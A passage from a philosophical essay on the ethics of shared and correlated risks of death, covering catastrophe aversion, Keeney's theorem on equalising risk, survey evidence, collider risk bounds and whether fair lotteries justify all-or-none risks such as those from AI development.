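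This argument seems to prove too much. In a well-known kind of case from the philosopher Frank Jackson, a doctor can give a patient a safe drug that partly relieves her condition, or one of two other drugs. One of these would cure the patient and the other would kill her, but the doctor can't tell which is which. She should clearly give the safe drug, and the additive function ranks it first. But an adviser who knew the facts would always rank the curative drug first. The doctor therefore knows that the adviser would reject one of her comparisons between the safe drug and the other two. She is still right to make both comparisons, because she doesn't know which one the adviser would reject. Someone who uses the EEDE is in the same position.

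### Taking people's earlier chances into account

Perhaps the conflict depends on too narrow a view of outcomes. Diamond's objection to Harsanyi suggests that a person who dies after having had a good chance of survival may be in a different moral position from one who never had a chance. Fleurbaey and colleagues allow the value of someone's final situation to depend on how she would have fared in other states and how likely those states were. They also drop the assumption that individuals maximise expected utility. With these changes they found some additional room for egalitarian functions, as they had hoped.

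Under the full set of conditions, which includes two forms of separability, the function must again be a sum of terms, one for each person. If the function also respects people's own judgments about gambles that would leave everyone equally well off, each term depends only on that person's prospects before the outcome is known. The function is then a version of ex ante egalitarianism, so neither correlation nor inequality in the final outcome can affect it.

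Under the weaker form of separability, it doesn't matter how well off people are if they face no risk and the decision doesn't affect them. Under the stronger form, even the presence of such people makes no difference when everyone else faces an equal risk. Giving up the stronger form allows a second family of functions, one of which responds to correlation. In each outcome, this function mixes the well-being each person actually gets with the well-being she could expect, then takes the geometric mean of these mixtures across people. It then takes the expected value of those means.

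With equal parts of each, Ann's mixture is 0.75 if she lives and 0.25 if she dies, because she could expect 0.5. The function scores the one-victim risk at about 0.43, independent risks at 0.47 and the all-or-none risk at 0.5. The order is the same as with the EEDE, but the differences are smaller because even the person who dies gets some credit for the chance she had. But functions of this kind work only while everyone's mixture stays above a fixed minimum, so they can't rank every possible gamble.

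All of these results assume a scale of well-being for both comparing people and measuring how much risk is worth running. Fleurbaey and Zuber (2022), in *A new puzzle in the social evaluation of risk*, show that such a scale is hard to justify. They prove that no way of assessing individual well-being can be rational, respect people's preferences and ignore their attitudes to risk when no risk is involved. If Ann is much more cautious than Bob, even the score of a risk they share depends on which of these principles we give up.

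## Aversion to catastrophes and the equal sharing of risk

None of the functions compared so far gives an all-or-none risk a worse score than an independent risk of the same size. Yet many people have the intuition that a hundred deaths at once are worse than a hundred separate deaths. *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe* (Rheinberger and Treich, 2016) discusses an example from the legal scholar Cass Sunstein. One environmental problem will certainly kill 200 people, another has a 50% chance of killing 400, and a third has a one-in-a-million chance of killing 200 million. The expected number of deaths is 200 for each problem. Sunstein would deal with the third problem first, because he thinks losing 200 million people would be much more than a million times as bad as losing 200.

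*Catastrophe aversion* is a preference for avoiding large losses of life at once when the expected number of deaths is the same. A simple model sets the badness of an outcome equal to the square of the number of deaths, so the first death adds 1, the second adds 3 and the third adds 5. Suppose again that Ann and Bob each have a 50% chance of dying.

| | One-victim | Independent | All-or-none |
|---|---|---|---|
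| Chance that nobody dies | 0 | 25% | 50% |
| Chance that one dies | 100% | 50% | 0 |
| Chance that both die | 0 | 25% | 50% |
| Expected cost | 1 | 1.5 | 2 |

The EEDE gives the reverse order. The gaps grow with the population. In a population of 40 million, the expected square of the number of deaths is 1 in Wheel, 2 in Guns and 40 million in Gas. Squaring is an extreme choice, but even if the number of deaths is raised only to the power of 1.1, Gas is almost six times as bad as Wheel.

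In *Catastrophe Aversion and Risk Equity in an Interdependent World*, Bernard, Rheinberger and Treich (2017) define "more catastrophic" without choosing a particular power of the number of deaths. One pattern of risk is *more catastrophic* than another if expected deaths are the same and its expected total is at least as high on every scale that counts each further death at least as much as the one before. They prove that when two people's individual risks are fixed, one pattern is more catastrophic than another exactly when it is more correlated. In larger groups where everyone has the same individual risk, the most catastrophic pattern is the one in which either everyone dies or no one does.

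### Keeney's theorem

In 1980 the decision analyst Ralph Keeney showed that catastrophe aversion conflicts with another attractive aim, sharing risk equally. A policy makes individual risks more equal if it moves some risk from a more exposed person to a less exposed one without making the second person the more exposed of the two. Keeney proved that any such change makes the death toll more catastrophic if everyone's risks are independent both before and after the change.

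Suppose Ann's risk is 80% and Bob's is 20%. The chance that both die is 0.8 × 0.2, or 16%. If a policy gives each of them a 50% risk instead, that chance rises to 25%. Expected deaths are still one, so the chance that neither dies must rise by the same amount. With squared costs, the expected cost goes up from 1.32 to 1.5. In general, if *p*₁ is the larger risk, *p*₂ the smaller one and *δ* the amount moved:

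(*p*₁ − *δ*)(*p*₂ + *δ*) = *p*₁*p*₂ + *δ*(*p*₁ − *p*₂ − *δ*)

The left-hand side is the new chance that both die, and the last term is positive as long as the transfer doesn't reverse the order of the two risks. Adding other people with independent risks doesn't change the result.

Someone who is averse to catastrophes and can only choose among independent risks should want to concentrate danger on a few people. With two people, the ideal would be for one to face certain death and the other no risk, since then exactly one person dies. Fleurbaey agrees with Keeney that this violates the most basic idea of fairness in sharing risk.

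It helps to see how large the conflict is. Suppose a thousand people face a danger with 100 expected deaths.

| Pattern | Individual risk | Expected cost (deaths squared) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 named people die | 100% for 100 people, 0 for the rest | 10,000 |
| A lottery always kills exactly 100 | 10% for everyone | 10,000 |
| Independent risks | 10% for everyone | 10,090 |
| All-or-none risk | 10% for everyone | 100,000 |

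Moving from the most unequal pattern to equal independent risks raises the disvalue by less than 1%. Moving from independent risks to an all-or-none risk multiplies it by almost ten, although nobody's individual risk changes. In terms of catastrophe aversion, the lottery is as good as naming the victims, and it shares the risk equally. Keeney's conflict therefore depends on the assumption that the risks are independent.

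### Connected risks and unknown connections

Bernard and colleagues ask what happens without that assumption. In their example, two people start with independent risks of death, one of 50% and the other of 25%. A policy then gives each person a 37.5% risk. Whether this makes the death toll more catastrophic depends on how the policy changes the correlation between the risks.

| | Chance of no deaths | Chance of one | Chance of two | Expected cost (deaths squared) |
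|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the policy | 37.5% | 50% | 12.5% | 1 |
| After, correlation −0.6 | 25% | 75% | 0 | 0.75 |
| After, correlation −0.07 | 37.5% | 50% | 12.5% | 1 |
| After, correlation 1 | 62.5% | 0 | 37.5% | 1.5 |

There is provably always a critical level of correlation above which the more equal arrangement is also the more catastrophic one. The conflict between equalizing risk and avoiding catastrophe remains unless the policy lowers the correlation enough. With more than two people, the correlations between pairs are not enough to determine whether the conflict arises, because three risks can be uncorrelated in pairs and still not be independent.

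Technology can easily make catastrophes more likely while making individual risks more equal. Bernard and colleagues imagine a better navigation system for cars that makes bad drivers nearly as safe as good ones, but a bug in its software might crash every car on the same day.

Often nobody knows how the risks are connected. In *Equity and Aggregate Ambiguity*, Blanchet, Liu and colleagues (2026) consider an earthquake that threatens three buildings when a planner can fully protect only two of them. She can protect two and leave the third, for survival chances of (1, 1, 0), so that exactly one will collapse, or she can spread the protection evenly, for chances of (2/3, 2/3, 2/3). The expected number of collapses is one either way, but with even protection the actual number could be anything from zero to three. If the buildings stand on similar ground, perhaps all three will survive or fall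 together. If they don't, it might be almost certain that exactly one will collapse.

Blanchet and colleagues prove that this is true in general. One allocation is more equal than another if and only if it allows every pattern of total losses that the other allows. Some allocations can't be ranked against each other in this way. With two people, survival chances of (0, 1) always result in exactly one death. Chances of (1/2, 1/2) allow any probability from 0 to 50% that both die, so the expected square of the number of deaths can range from 1 to 2. A catastrophe-averse planner who prepares for the worst case will choose (0, 1), which dooms one person. A planner who thinks the one-victim pattern is just as possible as the all-or-none pattern has less reason to do so, and anyone who cares about fairness will want very good evidence that the danger is shared before accepting such a sacrifice.

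### What surveys have found

Officials have tended to assume that the public is averse to catastrophes. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission wrote in 1975 that people seemed to accept many small accidents more readily than rare severe ones. Under some safety rules, an accident that would kill ten times as many people must be less than a tenth as likely.

Rheinberger and Treich reviewed the surveys and found more evidence against catastrophe aversion than for it. Of the nineteen results they list, thirteen point to a preference for the more catastrophic option, three point to catastrophe aversion and three are mixed.

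For a 1995 study, Jones-Lee and Loomes asked 222 people about accidents on the London Underground. Only 20% agreed that 25 to 30 deaths in a single accident would be worse than the same number in separate accidents, while 67% thought the separate accidents would be worse. Asked how to spend a safety budget, 23% wanted to use it against large accidents. Slovic and colleagues had earlier asked several hundred students whether to reduce accidents that kill one person or accidents that kill 300. More than 70% chose to reduce the single-death accidents, even though reducing the large ones would have lowered expected deaths by 10%.

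In another study, Hammerton and colleagues gave 118 people a choice much like the one between Wheel and Guns. They asked whether society should sacrifice one anonymous person to save 99 others, or let each of the hundred face an independent 1% risk of death. Of the 118, 100 approved of the sacrifice, the catastrophe-averse answer. But when Keller and Sarin repeated the question with 53 people, 42 preferred the independent risks.

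Keller and Sarin also described a hundred islanders threatened by a disease, half of them northerners and half southerners. There was enough serum to lower everyone's risk of death to 10%, or to lower the northerners' risk to 5% and leave the southerners' at 15%. All but one of the 53 people chose the equal doses, although by Keeney's theorem this makes the death toll more catastrophic. This is weak evidence about attitudes to catastrophes, because the death toll typically varies by almost the same amount under both plans, and when Keller and Sarin asked which plan was fairer, people nearly always named the one they had chosen. They probably cared about the southerners and didn't notice the spread of possible deaths.

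The answers also depend on wording. In a problem from Tversky and Kahneman, a disease threatens 600 people. One programme saves exactly 200, and the other has a one-third chance of saving everyone and a two-thirds chance of saving no one. When the outcomes were described as lives saved, 72% chose the certain result, but when the same outcomes were described as deaths, 78% chose the gamble. In a later version by Druckman that described the outcomes both ways, 43% chose the certain result.

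Aversion to catastrophes also seems to depend on the type of danger. Itaoka and colleagues found it in choices about nuclear power. Rheinberger found the reverse for road accidents, where people's choices fitted a model in which how bad a crash is equals the number of deaths raised to the power of 0.84, so six deaths in one crash count as about four and a half deaths in separate crashes. Twenty-two senior French officials were strongly averse to catastrophes, but they were responsible for local safety and may have been thinking about their duties.

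These surveys do not show that people welcome catastrophes, since most of the questions were about fewer than a thousand deaths and all were hypothetical. Some people may have chosen the gamble because they wanted a chance that nobody would die, which is close to Tadros's reason for preferring separate coins. Others may find it hard to feel the difference between large numbers. Rheinberger and Treich discuss both explanations, but only the first gives a moral reason for the choice. In *Modeling the Societal Impact of Fatal Accidents*, Slovic, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1984) doubt that any formula based only on the number of deaths can describe how much an accident matters to society, partly because an accident can be a sign of future trouble.

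The surveys also ask people to judge as planners, whereas a contractualist would rather know how much people mind their *own* risk when others share it. According to Rheinberger and Treich, an experiment by Friedl and colleagues found that people would pay more to insure against a financial loss if it was independent of other people's losses. *Catastrophic Risk Perception and the Shared Burden Effect* (Manghi and Di Cagno, 2025) describes similar findings about earthquake insurance, which people were less willing to buy when the risk was described as one to the whole community. But people may have expected the government to help after a shared disaster, which nobody could expect after extinction.

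### Colliders and 120 certain deaths

Around 2000, physicists discussed whether a new particle collider at Brookhaven in the United States could destroy the Earth by creating an exotic form of matter. The theoretical arguments against this possibility were strong. Dar and colleagues also argued from astronomical observations that the probability was below two in a hundred million over the collider's ten-year life, which they called a safe bound.

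Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, replied that the bound was not reassuring by itself. With a world population of six billion, it allows up to 120 expected deaths. Kent then argues as follows:

1. A gamble with lives is at least as bad as its expected cost.
2. Each further death costs at least as much as the one before.
3. So a two-in-a-hundred-million chance of killing six billion people is at least as bad as the certainty of killing 120.
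4. Nobody would have authorised the collider if it had been certain to kill 120 people.
5. So a risk as high as the bound would also be unacceptable.

Kent isn't claiming that the risk was this high. The observations were consistent with no risk at all, and the question was only whether the bound was low enough without the theoretical arguments. Kent compares the collider with British rules on radioactive waste and suggests that the acceptable risk of killing everyone should be well below one in a thousand trillion (10⁻¹⁵) per year. That figure ignores future generations, and counting them would make it about ten million times smaller.

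The argument requires only that each further death be at least as bad as the one before, which is weaker than strict catastrophe aversion. If every death adds the same amount of harm, the collider risk and the 120 deaths are equally bad, which is enough for the third step. Someone who uses the EEDE with a square root would treat each further death as less bad, and so would reject the second step and judge the 120 certain deaths about twice as bad as the collider risk.

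Contractualists disagree here, as they do over Wheel and Gas. If the 120 victims would be chosen at random from the whole world, ex ante contractualists agree with Kent that the 120 deaths and the collider's risk are equally hard to justify, though they may think both are acceptable. For ex post contractualists who compare complaints one at a time, the strongest complaint against the 120 deaths is fifty million times as strong as the strongest complaint against the collider. Alvaro de Rujula, who led a safety panel at the European laboratory CERN, called it "absurd" to multiply the risk by the world's population. An ex post contractualist could defend that remark but would have to accept its implications for other shared risks.

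### The worry about later generations

Catastrophe aversion threatens Fleurbaey's axiom that people who will all end up equally well off may follow their shared expected interests. He replies that the aversion is attractive only because we worry that a catastrophe for one generation would endanger the existence of the next. In his framework, the population already includes everyone who matters, including future people, so a catastrophe cannot harm anyone outside it.

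This explains some of the appeal of Sunstein's third problem, and probably more of the appeal of preventing extinction. It doesn't explain why some people think one plane crash with a hundred victims is worse than a hundred fatal car crashes, since neither puts the next generation at risk. But a similar explanation may work. The US President and Vice President don't travel together, because the country would be in serious trouble if it lost both at once. A village that loses most of its adults in one day may not recover, whereas if the same number of deaths were spread across a whole country, every village would survive. In these cases the extra harm falls on survivors, and an evaluator who includes their losses doesn't need to give the deaths themselves extra weight.

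Rheinberger and Treich describe a function from Bommier and Zuber that can express catastrophe aversion by giving the second survivor less value than the first. It ranks the all-or-none risk to Ann and Bob below the one-victim risk because the all-or-none risk might leave nobody alive. It might be especially important that somebody survives if there will be a future for that person to carry on. But it is harder to see why the first survivor should count for more if Ann and Bob are strangers and the rest of the world continues without them.

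### Who could complain of the extra cost?

If the badness of a disaster grows with the square of the number of deaths, a disaster that kills a hundred people is as bad as ten thousand separate deaths, or a hundred for each victim. The victims' complaints could account for all of this badness only if each complaint were a hundred times as strong as that of someone who dies alone. But each victim loses one life, and the other deaths could hardly make that loss a hundred times as bad for her.

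Assigning the badness to the deaths in order does not help either. The hundredth death adds 199 to the total and the first adds only 1, so the person ranked hundredth in Steuwer's ranking would need a far stronger complaint than the person ranked first. If they lose equally much, only an arbitrary tie-break puts one above the other. Steuwer gives a second death no less weight because it is just as bad for the person who dies, which is also a reason not to give it more.

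Survivors can complain on their own behalf about the collapse of their village or country, so a contractualist can support extra precautions against many large disasters. But these complaints don't keep growing with the death toll, because fewer people are left to make them. A disaster that killed 90% of humanity would leave hundreds of millions of people with terrible losses to complain of, whereas human extinction would leave nobody to complain. If catastrophe aversion is only a concern for survivors, it gives no extra reason to avoid extinction.

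A contractualist could instead treat the size of a catastrophe as an impersonal consideration, as Frick does with overall well-being. But this consideration may then count against an option that is better for everyone. Suppose Ann and Bob must face either separate 50% risks of death or a shared risk of 40%. The expected square of the number of deaths is 1.5 for the separate risks and 1.6 for the shared one, so a catastrophe-averse planner who minimizes this quantity chooses the separate risks. Yet the shared risk would give both Ann and Bob a better chance of surviving, and would reduce the chance that anyone dies from 75% to 40%. The planner couldn't justify Ann's additional ten percentage points of risk by appealing to a benefit to Bob, because his risk rises by the same amount.

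## Fair chances and lotteries when all share one fate

If somebody has to expose Ann and Bob to danger, it seems fair at least to expose them equally. In 1967 the economist Peter Diamond used an example to show why equal chances might matter. In Fleurbaey's version, an indivisible prize is worth 4 to whoever gets it. You can give it to Ann outright or toss a coin to decide between her and Bob. Diamond thinks the coin toss is better. But either way, one of them ends up with 4 and the other with 0, so a utilitarian is indifferent, and so is an egalitarian who looks only at final well-being.

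### What the coin toss is for

Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve discuss two explanations of why the toss is fairer, using labels from Wasserman's *Let them Eat Chances* (1996). On the *prophylactic* view, the toss is fair because it prevents favoritism. On the *distributive* view, a chance of the prize is itself something to share, and the toss gives Ann and Bob equal chances.

Wasserman begins with the US draft lottery, which people challenged in 1940 and again in 1970 because officials seemed not to have mixed the lots thoroughly. Nobody suspected that the officials had meant to favor anyone or knew whom the flaw would hurt. The draft was therefore fair on the prophylactic view, but on the distributive view it was unfair if some men really had a worse chance than others of avoiding the army, even though nobody knew it.

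The prophylactic view also makes lotteries less important than they seem. In *From Choice to Chance?*, Henning points out that a rescuer who can save only one of two people can avoid favoritism without a lottery, for instance by saving whoever has the next birthday. This rule may give the two people very different chances, but it doesn't treat either as worth more.

John Broome thinks chances matter for a further reason. On his theory, a person has a *claim* to a good if someone owes her that good, and fairness requires satisfying people's claims in proportion to their strength. Saunders (2008), in *The equality of lotteries*, similarly argues that a lottery is fair because it gives each person an equal chance as a surrogate for her equal claim. But according to Piller, in *Treating Broome Fairly*, critics are wrong to think Broome's argument depends on a chance being a substitute for the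 good. The toss gives Ann and Bob equal chances but still treats them unequally in another respect, because only one of them gets the prize, so it is second best. Giving the prize to neither would be perfectly fair, but usually wrong, because it would waste the prize and fairness isn't all that matters.

### Describing the loser's chance

Diamond's preference seems to conflict with the Principle of Full Information. If you knew how the coin would land and cared only about final well-being, you would be indifferent between tossing it and giving Ann the prize, so you should be indifferent now.

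Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve show that someone who holds the distributive view can avoid this conflict by describing the outcomes more fully. Bob ends up with nothing whether Ann gets the prize outright or he loses the toss, but the toss gives him an even chance of winning. Losing the toss is therefore less unfair to him, so with full information you would prefer the toss however the coin landed. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve treat the case of the two boys with failing sight the same way. The boy who does badly with the risky medicine had an even chance of full sight, and this counts in the medicine's favor, though perhaps not enough to justify using it.

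If people's chances matter, so does when we measure them. Once Ann has won the toss, Bob no longer has a chance, so it might seem fairer to toss again, and to keep tossing forever. Fleurbaey mentions a reply by the economists Epstein and Segal, who would measure people's chances only at one relevant time, so that one fair toss is enough.

Henning objects that chances aren't benefits. Suppose several hungry people want the only can of food, and you give each of them a can opener before deciding who gets the can. Each has a reason to want an opener, in case she gets the can, but offering the openers as consolation to those who go hungry would be a mean joke. Henning thinks chances are similar. Before the toss, Bob's expected well-being already includes his chance of winning, so treating the chance as an additional good would be double counting. After he loses, the chance is worth nothing to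 him. Henning quotes Hare's remark that someone who dies is "not significantly better off for having had a high chance of living".

Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve agree that a lost chance does nothing for Bob's well-being. On the distributive view, though, the fact that he had a fair chance satisfies his interest in fair treatment, which they keep separate from his well-being. This is a good reply, but it limits what a lost chance can justify. If Bob asks why Ann got the prize and he didn't, you can tell him that he had the same chance, but having had it doesn't make his death any less bad for him if he is about to die.

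### Ann and Bob again

Bardier, Fleurbaey and Zuber (2022), in *Accounting for ex ante Fairness in ex post Welfare Assessment*, compare three ways of distributing good and bad results between two people. Diamond would rather give them equal chances than choose the loser in advance. Broome prefers a gamble in which both win or both lose to one that always produces a winner and a loser, because the two people then end up equal as well as having equal chances.

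One of their families of functions agrees with both. It starts with the equally distributed equivalent of each outcome, as the EEDE does, and lowers that value if people had unequal prospects. The table applies it to deaths, using square roots and counting life as 1 and death as 0.

| | Bob chosen to die | One-victim | Independent | All-or-none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann's risk of death | 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
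| Bob's risk of death | 100% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Chance that only one of them dies | 100% | 100% | 50% | 0 |
| Score | 0.243 | 0.25 | 0.375 | 0.5 |

The equal chance in the one-victim case adds only 0.007 to the score, though it would add more under a function that penalized unequal prospects more heavily. Otsuka thinks such a chance "should not count for that much". Spiekermann, in *Good Reasons for Losers*, thinks it may count for more, because we can give the victim of a fair lottery the true reason that she could easily have won. That would be false for someone whose genes had already doomed her.

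If the risks are independent, the equal chance matters in the same way whenever only Ann or only Bob dies. It has no such role when the risk is all-or-none. If the disaster happens, Ann and Bob both die after an even chance of living, but there is no unequal result for that chance to make less unfair. The risk also doesn't select between them, so there is no favoritism to prevent and no loser who was owed a fair chance of winning.

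There would be no unfairness between Ann and Bob even if their shared risk were 99%, or if someone decided to kill them both. So its absence can't show that exposing them to the risk was acceptable.

### "Why me?" and "Why at all?"

Piller tells a story about the philosopher Sidney Morgenbesser, whom police beat during the 1968 protests at Columbia University. Morgenbesser reportedly said that it was unjust to beat innocent protesters but not unfair, since everyone got beaten. Piller also imagines a teacher who marks every essay by rolling dice. The teacher treats all the students the same, but they can complain that the teacher should have read their work.

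On Piller's account of Broome, people's claims create two requirements, one to satisfy them and the other to satisfy them in proportion to their strength. Only the second belongs to fairness. If you can satisfy everyone's equal claims or nobody's, both options are equally fair, but you should obviously satisfy everyone's. If an all-or-none disaster killed everyone, their equal claims to life would go equally unsatisfied.

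Saunders (2010), in *Fairness between competing claims*, objects to this purely comparative idea of fairness, on which fairness itself doesn't require anyone to satisfy the claims. If he is right, exposing everyone to a risk without good reason may be unfair as well as wrong. On either view, equal exposure answers the complaint that some people were put in danger and others weren't, but it doesn't explain why anybody was put in danger. An AI developer who says "we all face the same risk" still needs to justify the risk by its benefits or in some other way.

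The reason Spiekermann offers to losers doesn't fill this gap. If a risky vaccine disables some children, Spiekermann would tell them that they could easily have benefited, and that the children who did benefit would have heard the same reason if they had been harmed. After an all-or-none disaster, there are no such beneficiaries among the people exposed. And if everyone is dead, nobody can give or hear a reason, so any justification has to come beforehand.

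### Shelters, age and outsiders

Suppose a disaster has a 1% chance of happening and would kill everyone except people in shelters, which have room for one person in ten. The risk is no longer all-or-none, so fair chances matter again. If the government reserves the places for its friends, they face no risk and everyone else faces 1%. If it draws lots, each person's risk before the draw is 0.9%. A disaster would still have unequal results, but those left outside would have had the same chance of a place as those inside. On Broome's theory, it would be even fairer to leave the shelters empty, but the lives they could save are surely a good enough reason to fill them.

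The choice of lottery may matter too. Spiekermann discusses reusing lottery numbers that once determined where people went to university. A loser with a different number would have studied elsewhere, made different friends and perhaps become quite a different person, so it is unconvincing to tell him that he could easily have won. The same objection would apply to giving shelter places to people who happen to have grown up near an old mine, but not to holding a new draw.

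If the disaster never happens, everyone survives, but some people will have lived with a risk that others escaped. Bardier and colleagues describe a second family of functions, which gives more weight to people whose prospects were worse. These functions can favor a transfer from people who had shelters to people who didn't, even if both groups end up equally well off.

Differences in age are harder to deal with, because a twenty-year-old has far more years to lose from a shared risk than an eighty-year-old. Piller notes that the strength of people's claims depends on what they are claims to. If people have a claim to a reasonably long life, the twenty-year-old's is stronger, and equal exposure doesn't treat the two in proportion to their claims. If they only have a claim to the same protection as others, their claims are equal and so equal exposure is proportionate. A lottery can't help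 the twenty-year-old, because nobody can lower her share of an all-or-none risk without lowering everyone else's. The remaining options are to reduce the whole risk or to give her some other benefit.

Equal exposure within a group also doesn't answer complaints against people outside it. In Gas, Californians bear the risk so that people in the Midwest can survive the comet. If the government could instead send the gas to another state with the same population, it could toss a coin between the two. This would prevent favoritism between the states and halve each Californian's risk to one in 80 million. But if a company draws lots to decide which population to endanger and never includes its owners in the draw, it can't tell the victims that they could easily have changed places with the owners. Human extinction would leave no outsiders, although someone who profits from a dangerous technology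 and dies of old age before the danger arrives comes close to being one. (That AI developers may gain more than others who share the risk is a separate inequality.)

### Drawing lots between patients and the public

In *Against Fair Chances*, Eyal asks whether it is fair to spend an entire HIV budget on prevention because prevention is more cost-effective, leaving infected patients with no hope of treatment. Arthur, the philanthropist in Curran's (2025) case, faces a similar choice between treating ten dying patients and funding research that would lower a hundred million people's shared risk by five in ten million. A lottery would give both groups some chance of being helped.

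In *Fairness and the Strengths of Agents' Claims*, Sharadin states Broome's rule that when claims differ in strength, each claimant's relative chance of winning should match the relative strength of her claim. The odds then depend on how Arthur measures the claims and whether he adds them up. The table gives the chance that he would fund the research, first for his own small reduction in risk and then for a reduction of one percentage point.

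| How Arthur sets the odds | Five in ten million | One percentage point |
|---|---|---|
| One patient's claim against one inhabitant's, discounted by probability | 1 in 2 million | About 1% |
| One patient's claim against one inhabitant's, not discounted | 50% | 50% |
| All the patients' claims against all the inhabitants' discounted claims | 83% | 99.999% |

In the last row, each person gets lottery tickets in proportion to her claim, so the inhabitants' hundred million tiny claims far outweigh the patients' ten large ones. Contractualists who reject aggregation should reject this lottery too. Broome (1998), in *Kamm on fairness*, also doesn't let numbers affect the fair odds, and argues that the only fair way to choose between saving five people and saving one is to toss a coin.

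Yet Broome thinks you should save the five without tossing a coin, because the greater good outweighs the unfairness. Arthur's research would also save five times as many people on average as the treatment, so someone who agrees with Broome might fund the research without a lottery. But if the inhabitants' claims are discounted, fairness strongly favors the patients, whereas it doesn't favor the one person over the five. The greater good would then have more unfairness to outweigh in Arthur's case than in Broome's.

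Holding the lottery hardly seems fair if the odds are one in two million. Piller discusses an objection from the philosopher Brad Hooker, who imagines that you need a medicine to save your life and he needs it to save his little finger. Hooker thinks it is completely fair to give you the medicine without first giving him a one-in-a-thousand chance of getting it. Piller replies that Broome's theory allows this, because a weighted lottery avoids the unfairness of ignoring the weaker claim but risks the greater unfairness of satisfying it instead of the stronger one. Piller thinks the lottery is worth holding when the claims are close, say 51 to 49, but not when one is far stronger.

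For Arthur, the claims are far from equal in strength. A one-in-two-million chance of getting the research would lower each inhabitant's risk of death by about one in four trillion, and nobody could reasonably mind losing that. Even if the research lowered the risk by a percentage point, each patient's claim would be a hundred times as strong as an inhabitant's. With an all-or-none risk, the discounted claims are close in strength only if the research would save everyone from almost certain death.

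If risks are independent, an ex post contractualist could have a much better reason to hold a lottery. Some of the worst-off inhabitants would have complaints almost as strong as a patient's, so a contractualist who refused to let numbers break the near tie could toss a coin.
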